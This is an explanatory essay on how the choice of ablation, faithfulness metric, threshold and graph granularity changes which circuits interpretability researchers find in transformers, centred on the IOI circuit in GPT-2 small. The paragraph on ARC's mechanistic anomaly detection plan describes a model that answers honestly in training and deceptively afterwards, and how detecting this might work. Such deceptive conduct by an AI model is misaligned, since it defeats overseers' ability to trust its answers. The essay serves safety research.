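# How the choice of ablation, metric and threshold changes which parts of a neural network count as a circuit

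## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that produces one particular behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reconstruct the computations inside a trained network, roughly as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A language model has too many parts to study together, but if a few dozen of them account for some behaviour, a person can examine those and work out what each one does.

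To find a circuit, an analyst has to decide which parts of the network belong to it, because nothing in the network marks them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and they say explicitly that this definition depends on the method. An analyst who switches off the rest of the network in a different way, measures the loss in performance with a different metric, or accepts a larger loss may well find a different circuit.

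### A transformer drawn as a graph

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The residual stream does no processing of its own, but the layers communicate through it.

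Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, and each layer has several heads in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. A component is said to "read" from the stream when it computes on the current total, and to "write" to the stream when it adds its result.

Because the residual stream is a sum, we can describe the model as a graph. The input to any component splits into terms, one for each earlier component and one for the original token vector. The components are the graph's nodes, and these terms are its edges. A head in the second layer therefore has a direct edge to the MLP in the eleventh, although eight layers lie between them. The software that runs the model keeps only the running total, not the separate terms, but the two descriptions are mathematically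 equivalent.

Much circuit research still uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so 144 heads and 12 MLPs in all. Each head has three inputs: a query and a key, which together set how strongly one position draws on another, and a value, which is the material that the head copies. Each input has its own incoming edges. The heads in the first layer can read only the token vectors, so they have 12 × 3 = 36 edges. Each layer then adds 13 sources for the layers after it, so the heads in the twelfth layer have 144 sources and 36 × 144 = 5,184 edges. Over all layers, the heads receive 31,320 edges, the MLPs 1,014 and the final output 157, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) confirms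 it by this same count.

That number depends on how the graph is drawn. An analyst can split each MLP into neurons, or merge the query, key and value inputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at every token position. GPT-2 small then has about 590,000 edges on a short sentence, and Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, has more than 25 million. A statement that a circuit takes up one per cent of a model therefore means little unless the reader knows how the graph was drawn.

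### From a behaviour to a set of parts

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes a routine common to most earlier circuit studies. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect inputs that bring it out and choose a metric to measure it. They then decide how detailed the graph representing the network should be. Finally, they repeatedly remove parts of the graph to see which ones the behaviour doesn't need.

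The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple rule solves it: output the name that appears only once. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

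They measured the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit is the raw score a language model gives a token before it computes probabilities. To get the probabilities, the model exponentiates every token's logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 12, the logit difference is 3, and the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John", since e³ is roughly 20. If a component raises both logits by 5, the difference is still 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the measure for IOI because it is unaffected by parts of the model that only promote names in general. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong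 one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, with the rest going to other tokens.

Researchers then pair each original sentence, called the clean input, with a corrupted input that resembles it but lacks the information that determines the right answer. Wang and colleagues kept their templates and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and a name is still a sensible continuation, but no name occurs twice, so nothing indicates which one is the answer. Researchers call these ABC sentences, after the three different names.

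A comparison between the two inputs can only reveal parts of the model that handle the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about the country that Angela Merkel leads and the other about the country that Joe Biden leads. Swapping activations between them reveals components that deal with the person, but misses any component that registers that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. In IOI, a corrupted sentence that repeats Mary instead of John tests for something narrower than a sentence with three new names. Because the corrupted input helps define the task, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix the pairing of clean and corrupted inputs for every entrant to *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods.

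The analyst then ablates parts of the network, which means replacing an internal activation to remove the information it carried. In one common version, the analyst runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean sentence and substitutes the stored value at one head or edge. The replacement can also be zero or an average. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1.2, that head or edge mattered, but if it drops only to 3.48, the head or edge probably did not. A threshold determines which changes count as small. The search usually runs backwards from the output, starting with the components that act on it directly and continuing to those that feed them. Several algorithms now automate the search, some by testing each edge and others by estimating its effect from gradients.

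What remains at the end is a candidate, and the analyst tests it by ablating everything else at once. Hanna and colleagues write this test down for a graph with edges. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted input, and $i_e$ a switch that is 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. A component $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e \, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

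With every switch at 1, the model runs normally on the clean sentence, and with every switch at 0, it runs as it would on the corrupted one. A circuit with one or two per cent of the edges leaves nearly all switches at 0. If the model still predicts "Mary" with about the usual confidence, the few edges whose switches are at 1 carried the information needed for the task.

### The IOI circuit of 2022

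Wang and colleagues searched by hand. They used path patching, a form of ablation that replaces a head's contribution along selected routes and leaves its other effects alone. They applied it to the direct route from each head to the output and identified a few heads in the last layers. Three of these, which they named name mover heads, attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy them into the output. The name movers mostly copy "Mary", so the researchers next looked for what steers them away from "John". They found four heads in the preceding layers that lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" has already occurred, and where.

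Two more groups of heads fit the simple rule less well. A pair of negative name mover heads makes the right answer less likely. The other group appeared when the researchers ablated all three name movers together. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup name mover heads to the circuit. Backup heads make any search by ablation harder, since a part can look dispensable only because another takes over when it is removed.

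The published circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. That is 18% of the model's heads, though Wang and colleagues quote 1.1%, which is the share of pairs of head and token position. The circuit's boundary only separates some attention heads from others. The researchers took the rest of the model as given and left all the MLP layers running. They report that ablating every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

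To test the circuit, they ablated the heads outside it by replacing each activation with its average over ABC sentences from the same template. They did the same to heads inside the circuit at token positions where the circuit gives them no role. The mean logit difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, stress that this percentage compares two averages, and that the percentage for individual sentences can be far higher or lower.

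Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, that did about as well as the 26-head circuit's 87% on the same test. To tell such candidates apart, they introduced a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. If the model performs much better, it has components that the circuit lacks. The larger circuit did better than the smaller one by this standard when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found some that left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 logits apart, nearly the entire effect under study. They also checked for unnecessary heads, and found that each head in the circuit had at least one setting in which removing it changed the result by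 at least 1% of the original logit difference. Some heads contributed little, and another analyst could reasonably have dropped them.

### Scoring one circuit and comparing two

The word faithfulness covers the general idea behind the 87%: how closely a circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Current work often uses a normalised form, which *MIB* takes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also applies:

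$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen metric, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with all other parts ablated, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every part of the model is ablated. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model on this metric. The score can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components that reduce the logit difference might reach 4.35, which gives a faithfulness of 1.1. Such a circuit departs from the model's behaviour, even though its score looks excellent.

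Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's score by the full model's score, without subtracting the empty circuit's score from either. The two methods give the same result if the empty circuit scores zero. In the example above, their ratio would be 3.3 / 4.0, or 82.5% instead of 80%.

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits, researchers mostly use Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit has 100 edges, another has 60, and they share 40, the two together contain 120 distinct edges and the overlap is 40 / 120, or 0.33. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no parts in common score 0.

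This number can mislead in two ways. First, it depends on the circuits' sizes. A circuit of 50 edges that lies wholly inside a circuit of 200 has an overlap with it of only 0.25, even though the two analysts disagree only about where to stop. Second, it depends on whether one counts components or edges. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs but 32,491 edges, so two circuits can share many components but connect them by different edges. By Mahale's formula, two random sets of 200 edges have an overlap of about 0.003, so an overlap of 0.1 is far above chance but still far from agreement. Overlap also doesn't measure how well either circuit works. Hanna and colleagues found that a fast approximate search produced circuits whose components closely matched those of reference circuits, but on several tasks these circuits were less faithful than the ones from an improved version of the search.

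### The same-circuit claim

Suppose a developer tests a model on a thousand inputs and finds its behaviour acceptable, and an analyst then identifies the circuit behind that behaviour. The same-circuit claim is that the model will handle an untested input as it handled the others, because the new input runs through the same circuit.

No one can test every input, so a circuit that predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs would be useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting behaviour in new situations among the things that knowledge of a model's internals might make possible. Researchers already routinely assume a modest version of this. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), they typically build one dataset for a task and then interpret the resulting circuit as the mechanism for the whole task, which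 includes sentences outside the dataset.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes an ambitious version in its research plan *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan starts with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In every known case, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. When the model predicts a visible diamond for a new input, ARC wants to test whether the prediction arises for that normal reason or for another, such as tampering with the cameras. ARC hoped the same test might expose a model that answers honestly during training and deceptively afterwards. It expected the honest and deceptive answers to involve the same parts of the model, working by different mechanisms. If so, finding that the same parts were involved would not be enough to show that an answer was honest.

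In the IOI task, it can be hard to judge whether the same circuit is at work on different inputs. Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to design difficult inputs. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. The heads that normally lower attention to "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which does not happen in the sentences used to find the circuit. One could argue that this is the same circuit because the same heads take part, or that it is a different one because those heads behave differently. Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the mechanism in these examples.

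Identifying a circuit requires a boundary between the parts that belong to it and the rest of the network. Calling the entire graph of 32,491 edges the circuit is true but uninformative, because every input uses the whole graph. A claim that the circuit consists of 26 heads is informative because it could be false, but it depends on how the analyst chose those heads and on the sentences used to find them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that activation patching always uses particular sets of prompts, so its results don't support claims about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

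## Choosing how to switch off the rest of the network

To switch off an attention head in a running transformer, an analyst has to replace its output with something, even if only zeros. The choice of replacement affects which parts of the network count as part of the circuit.

### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, which removes everything the component wrote, including anything it writes on every input. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the stream for every text. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so removing it can wreck the output, even though it carried no information about the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but describes zero as an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to think it is a neutral state for a component. It therefore repeats the experiments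 with averages.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. The ABC sentences in the IOI test all call for a name at the end, so averaging over them keeps the information that a name comes next but removes information about the particular names in the sentence under study. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove both. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete without the reference set.

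Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. That input is usually the corrupted partner of the clean input, so whatever the two share stays in place, but some researchers draw it at random from a pool. Either way, the replacement adds information from the other input. Miller and colleagues give an example from a published circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with average activations, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because the replacements pushed it towards that athlete's sport.

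Gaussian-noise ablation doesn't require a second input sentence. The analyst adds random numbers to the vectors of some input tokens, such as the name of a landmark, and takes activations from the resulting run. The amount of noise determines how much information this removes. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the method's original study used.

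Li and Janson (2024) proposed a fifth option in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with a constant that the analyst fits by gradient descent to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. Like an average, this constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the individual sentence.

### An example with three parts

A small example shows how these choices change a circuit. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three numbers, A + B + C. A is always 2. B is +1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted input, and averages 0 over the reference set. C is 0.5 on both inputs but averages 0 over the reference set. C might depend on the place mentioned in the sentence, which is the same within a pair of inputs but differs between pairs. The output on the clean input is 3.5, and the effect of a part is the drop in this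 output when the analyst ablates that part alone.

| Part | Clean | Corrupted | Average | Effect, zero | Effect, mean | Effect, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.4, zero ablation gives the circuit ABC, mean ablation gives BC, and resampling from the corrupted partner gives B alone. With a threshold of 1.5, zero ablation gives A, mean ablation gives an empty circuit, and resampling gives B. The zero-ablation and resampling circuits now have no parts in common, even though the model is the same and both were computed correctly.

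The choice of ablation also matters when the analyst tests the finished circuit, because a circuit can score perfectly under the ablation used to find it and poorly under another. For example, if the circuit contains only B and the analyst ablates A and C, the output is 3.5 under resampling, 3 under mean ablation and 1 under zero ablation. The normalised faithfulness scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.29 respectively.

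The same thing happens in language models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, and uses corrupted-input activations for every circuit. It then switches to mean ablation and re-scores some circuits that complete Python documentation. Accuracy was 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. Among circuits from models without this training, those that still worked after a change of ablation generally kept most of the graph. If this holds generally, the very small circuits that are easiest to study are also the most sensitive to the choice of ablation.

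Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare the size of these replacements. They take a single direction in a component's output, such as one MLP neuron, and record its value $a$ on the clean input and $a'$ on the partner. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$, then a replacement value $v$ amounts to a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

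A dose of +1 keeps the clean value, −1 swaps in the partner's value, and 0 sets the value halfway between them. For B in the example, zero and mean ablation both give a dose of 0, while resampling gives −1. Resampling therefore moves B twice as far from its clean value, and the effect is 2 instead of 1. If B's clean and partner values were 5 and 3 instead of 1 and −1, zero ablation would give a dose of −4, far beyond either natural value.

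Random resampling gives the least steady dose. When half the pool has the clean answer and half the opposite one, each draw gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, or near −1, which reverses the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average over a balanced set, but not on each pair. When $a$ and $a'$ are close together, dividing by a small $\Delta$ produces large doses, up to 5.1 in magnitude in the data of Ahmad and colleagues, who studied true-or-false judgements in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. In tasks with more than two possible answers, the same replacement can give a different dose for each later component that reads it.

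### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues first showed in detail how far such choices affect published circuits. They describe an ablation by six settings:

- how finely the graph divides the model, for instance into heads or into neurons
- whether the ablation applies to nodes, edges or whole paths
- which value replaces the activation
- at which token positions
- whether the replacement destroys the clean signal or restores it
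- whether it applies to the circuit or to everything outside it

They listed these settings for seven earlier studies, including the IOI study, and no two of the seven matched on all six.

To find out whether the differences matter, the researchers used models whose true circuit is known. Tracr is a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. On the edge from the input to the attention head in the second layer, the only information the model uses is the position of each token.

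This edge belongs to the program's circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, and both answers are right. Zeros erase the positions, so the model fails. Resample ablation uses values from another input, where the third token is still in third place, so the replacement carries the same position and the output stays correct.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to grade three search algorithms. They treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but the algorithms searched with resampling or an approximation of it, so none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead graded the algorithms against the circuit that is correct under resampling. They also changed two of the algorithms to ablate edges directly, rather than ablating nodes and inferring the edges. All three then scored perfectly on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model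 that reverses a list.

Trained models have no known correct circuit to compare against, but Miller and colleagues varied the test that gave the IOI circuit its score of 87%. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of nodes. It fell when they used resampled activations instead of averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. It also fell when they ablated the parts outside the circuit at every token position, instead of following the positions that the circuit specifies. The version closest to the published hypothesis ablates edges at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Ablating the additional connections that edge ablation covers raised the logit difference, so on balance those connections had been lowering it.

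The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged the reference set beyond the seven or so ABC sentences per template that Wang and colleagues had averaged over. One likely reason is that an average over a few sentences still leans towards the names in them. Sentences that introduce the two names in one order scored consistently higher than sentences with the other order. The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing.

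Scores varied greatly from sentence to sentence. A few reached tens of thousands of per cent because the formula divides by the full model's logit difference, which can be close to zero. Such outliers are weak evidence about the circuit. But they don't account for all the variation, since the scores of the middle half of the sentences also spread over as much as 50 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. An analyst who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation. One who assumes that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the right one should use averages over IOI-like sentences. The Tracr result strongly supports this conclusion, since its two circuits correspond to different tasks, one that includes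 working out the positions and one that doesn't. The effect of the reference set's size is harder to explain as a difference in task. Nobody wants to know how GPT-2 small does IOI relative to seven particular sentences, so that variation looks more like measurement error.

### Nodes, edges and token positions

Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one. Node ablation is easier, but it can't separate a head's role in the behaviour from the other uses that later components make of its output.

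The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges also affects tests of a whole circuit. If the analyst ablates only the nodes outside the circuit, every connection among the nodes inside it keeps working, even those missing from the circuit diagram. Wang and colleagues described connections between specific heads but tested the circuit by ablating nodes, so they tested a larger graph than the one they had drawn. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges to test a circuit defined by edges, and ablating at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. Under zero ablation, Makou and colleagues found 35–90% accuracy in their larger models when they ablated whole components, and at most 0.5% when they ablated edges.

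A finer-grained test treats every complete path from input to output as separate, which distinguishes an attention head's influence through one chain of components from its influence through another. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this test often requires too much computation to be practical.

Most automatic searches add up an edge's estimated effects over all token positions, then keep or drop the edge at all of them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* identifies two errors this causes. An edge with effects of +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0, so it ranks below an edge with effects of 1 and 3. An edge with a large effect at a single position can also rank below edges with small effects at many positions.

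The researchers measured both errors for GPT-2 small on IOI. For the first, they ranked the edges with a method that lets positive and negative effects cancel, and again with one that doesn't. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made with the same method on different samples of the data differed in only 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

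Their own method estimates each edge's effect separately at each position and adds edges for the routes along which a head carries information from one position to another. This is simple if all sentences have the same number of tokens in the same roles. When sentences vary, the researchers divide each one into labelled spans. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer "Black Plague" in another sentence can both be labelled as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels.

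On a task about years, the position-aware circuits were as faithful as those found without positions and had orders of magnitude fewer edges. This is partly because a search that ignores position has to include an edge at every position even if only one position requires it. However, the position-aware method requires the labelled spans to come in the same order in every sentence, and in a lot of ordinary text they don't.

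### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

So far the analyst has started from the clean input and looked for replacements that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising when the replacements come from the corrupted run. In denoising, the analyst copies clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for those that restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

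Noising and denoising can give different circuits. Suppose a neuron produces the right answer only if two heads both supply input, like an AND gate. Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both heads and the neuron. Restoring one head does nothing while the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only the neuron. If either head is enough, like an OR gate, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds both heads and the neuron. Noising finds only the neuron, because when one head is corrupted, the other still supplies the input the neuron needs.

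Sufficiency is also easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, but only because the restored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied that information. Denoising finds a set of parts through which all the necessary information passes at some stage, while noising everything else shows which parts must stay intact from the input to the output.

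An analyst can test a finished circuit by running the clean input and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted input and restoring everything inside it. Both should produce the normal behaviour. Miller and colleagues point out that the second test is less strict if the analyst restores nodes, because the clean signal can then also travel along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

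### When other heads take over

Real models also contain OR-gate redundancy, such as the backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that when the researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. They found this surprising because no one ablates a model in normal use, and the ability to compensate seems to waste parameters.

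*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure such compensation. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but replacing its activation with one from an unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for about 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 on the ablation effect would exclude this head, despite its direct contribution of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda expect such a head usually to remain visible because compensation is incomplete. They cite work on the Hydra effect that found compensation of about 70%, which leaves about 30% of the ablation's effect measurable.

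Backup heads are harder to find. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any method that examines components one by one in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of primary heads, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

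The researchers tried this on the IOI circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, they removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at similar depth, and the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance.

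Gong and colleagues tested whether adding the new heads improved the circuit. They applied Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full model. Without backup heads, the circuit's loss differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced the gap to 0.24, slightly better than the published circuit's 0.30. Whether those heads belong in the circuit depends on what it is meant to explain, because they matter little in the normal run but a great deal for predicting what happens after an ablation.

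Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that these components respond to the name movers, or to whatever direction the analyst ablates, in the same fixed proportion before and after the ablation. In their account, a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose given to the earlier component, "own" is what the later one contributes at a dose of 0, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. If $\gamma$ is negative, the contribution rises as the ablation removes the earlier signal, and an observer sees compensation. The researchers call such components counterweights.

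Ahmad and colleagues tested this by fitting lines to three doses and predicting the results at doses in between. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 68 of the 81 directions they tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' figures are consistent with this in one respect, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. But the line holds only within the range of natural activations, and Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out components that really do switch on elsewhere.

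If the relationship is linear, the choice of ablation also determines how much backup an analyst measures. Ablating a head with a halfway value moves the dose from +1 to 0, which would raise a counterweight's contribution by the size of $\gamma$. Using the corrupted partner's value instead moves the dose to −1 and would raise the contribution by twice as much.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could do a task without a given component. They distinguish two ways that replacing the component's output can hurt performance, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the input that the component carried. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or disrupts the computation in later layers. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the component mattered. In the sports example above,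 accuracy falls from the full model's level to chance, which is one third, mostly because of deletion, and then falls to zero because of spoofing.

Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible. For a component $A$ it uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of inputs for the task, $M(X)$ the full model's output, and $M_A(X, a)$ the output when $a$ replaces the component's activation. The loss $L$ measures how far the two outputs differ. For $L$, Li and Janson use the KL divergence between the two outputs' probability distributions over all tokens. They start with $a$ at the component's average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

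In the three-part example, with squared error as the loss, the best constant is the average over the reference set, so optimal and mean ablation are the same. They differ in a real network because later layers are non-linear. An average of many activations can resemble none of them, and a different constant may disturb those layers less.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can give a lower loss than $a^*$. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so they can't do better than $a^*$, which is by definition the best constant. Random resampling uses many values, but its expected loss is an average of the losses from using each value as a constant, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The proof doesn't cover resampling from a corrupted partner, because the partner resembles the clean input and its activations still carry information about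 that input.

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP in GPT-2 small separately on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under random resampling, 33% of that under mean ablation and 89% of that under resampling from a corrupted partner. Optimal ablation also ranked the components by importance most similarly to resampling from corrupted partners, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and random resampling. Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage in the older measurements was due to spoofing.

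Optimal ablation also gave lower losses for whole circuits. The best 1,000-edge IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under corrupted-partner ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under random resampling. On this measure, a small part of the model accounts for much more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

Li and Janson also compared circuits worked out by hand with circuits of the same size optimised by an algorithm. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the other ablations, optimised circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made one had losses 84–85% lower. They take this as a sign that the other ablations penalise good circuits through spoofing. That follows if the hand-made circuits are close to correct, but such tests are partly meant to establish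 whether they are. The constants fitted in optimal ablation might also help any reasonable circuit reproduce the output, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its correct answers. The researchers kept several circuits fixed and fitted constants for everything outside them. Agreement with the model improved for some circuits that complete Python documentation, but large gaps remained for the IOI circuits, so spoofing can't fully explain those gaps.

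For factual recall, Li and Janson compared their method, which uses a fitted constant, with Gaussian noise. They took prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and removed the subject from the input of GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with a fitted constant, probably because noise leaves some trace of the subject. They then restored groups of five attention layers to see which recovered the answer. With fitted constants, layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average. The effect was weaker and more spread out with noise, where the best group recovered only 20.2% and the groups centred on layers 15–23 averaged 7.0%.

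The best constant for one component depends on which others the analyst ablates at the same time. A search that tests edges one by one would have to fit new constants at every step, which is too slow, so Li and Janson use a search that adjusts the circuit and the constants together. Mueller and colleagues also use the term "optimal ablation", but for a simpler procedure in their benchmark. They fit a constant for each component on its own and reuse it throughout the search. They also minimise the model's error on the task data, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the model's original output.

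### States the model never enters

Any of these replacements can put the network into a state that no text would produce. For example, if a head's natural outputs lie on a ring, their average falls inside the ring, where none of the outputs lie. The network's behaviour in such a state may differ from its behaviour on real text.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that activations outside the network's natural distribution are hard to avoid, even with values taken from real inputs. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, and one input gives $(r, 0)$ while another gives $(0, r)$. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input creates the state $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is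 $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The researchers also tested three common methods of intervening on language models and found that each shifted activations away from their natural distribution. None of the three was a test of a whole circuit, which replaces far more activations at once.

An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the next computation. For example, when a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result. The state is misleading when it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave unused. That pathway may even produce the answer the analyst hoped for, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues construct small networks in which this happens, and they stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim the analyst is making.

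It is still unclear how often interventions activate hidden pathways in trained models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a benchmark to help answer this. It uses pretrained models with added hidden pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. Researchers therefore know when an intervention has activated one, and can score methods that try to detect it.

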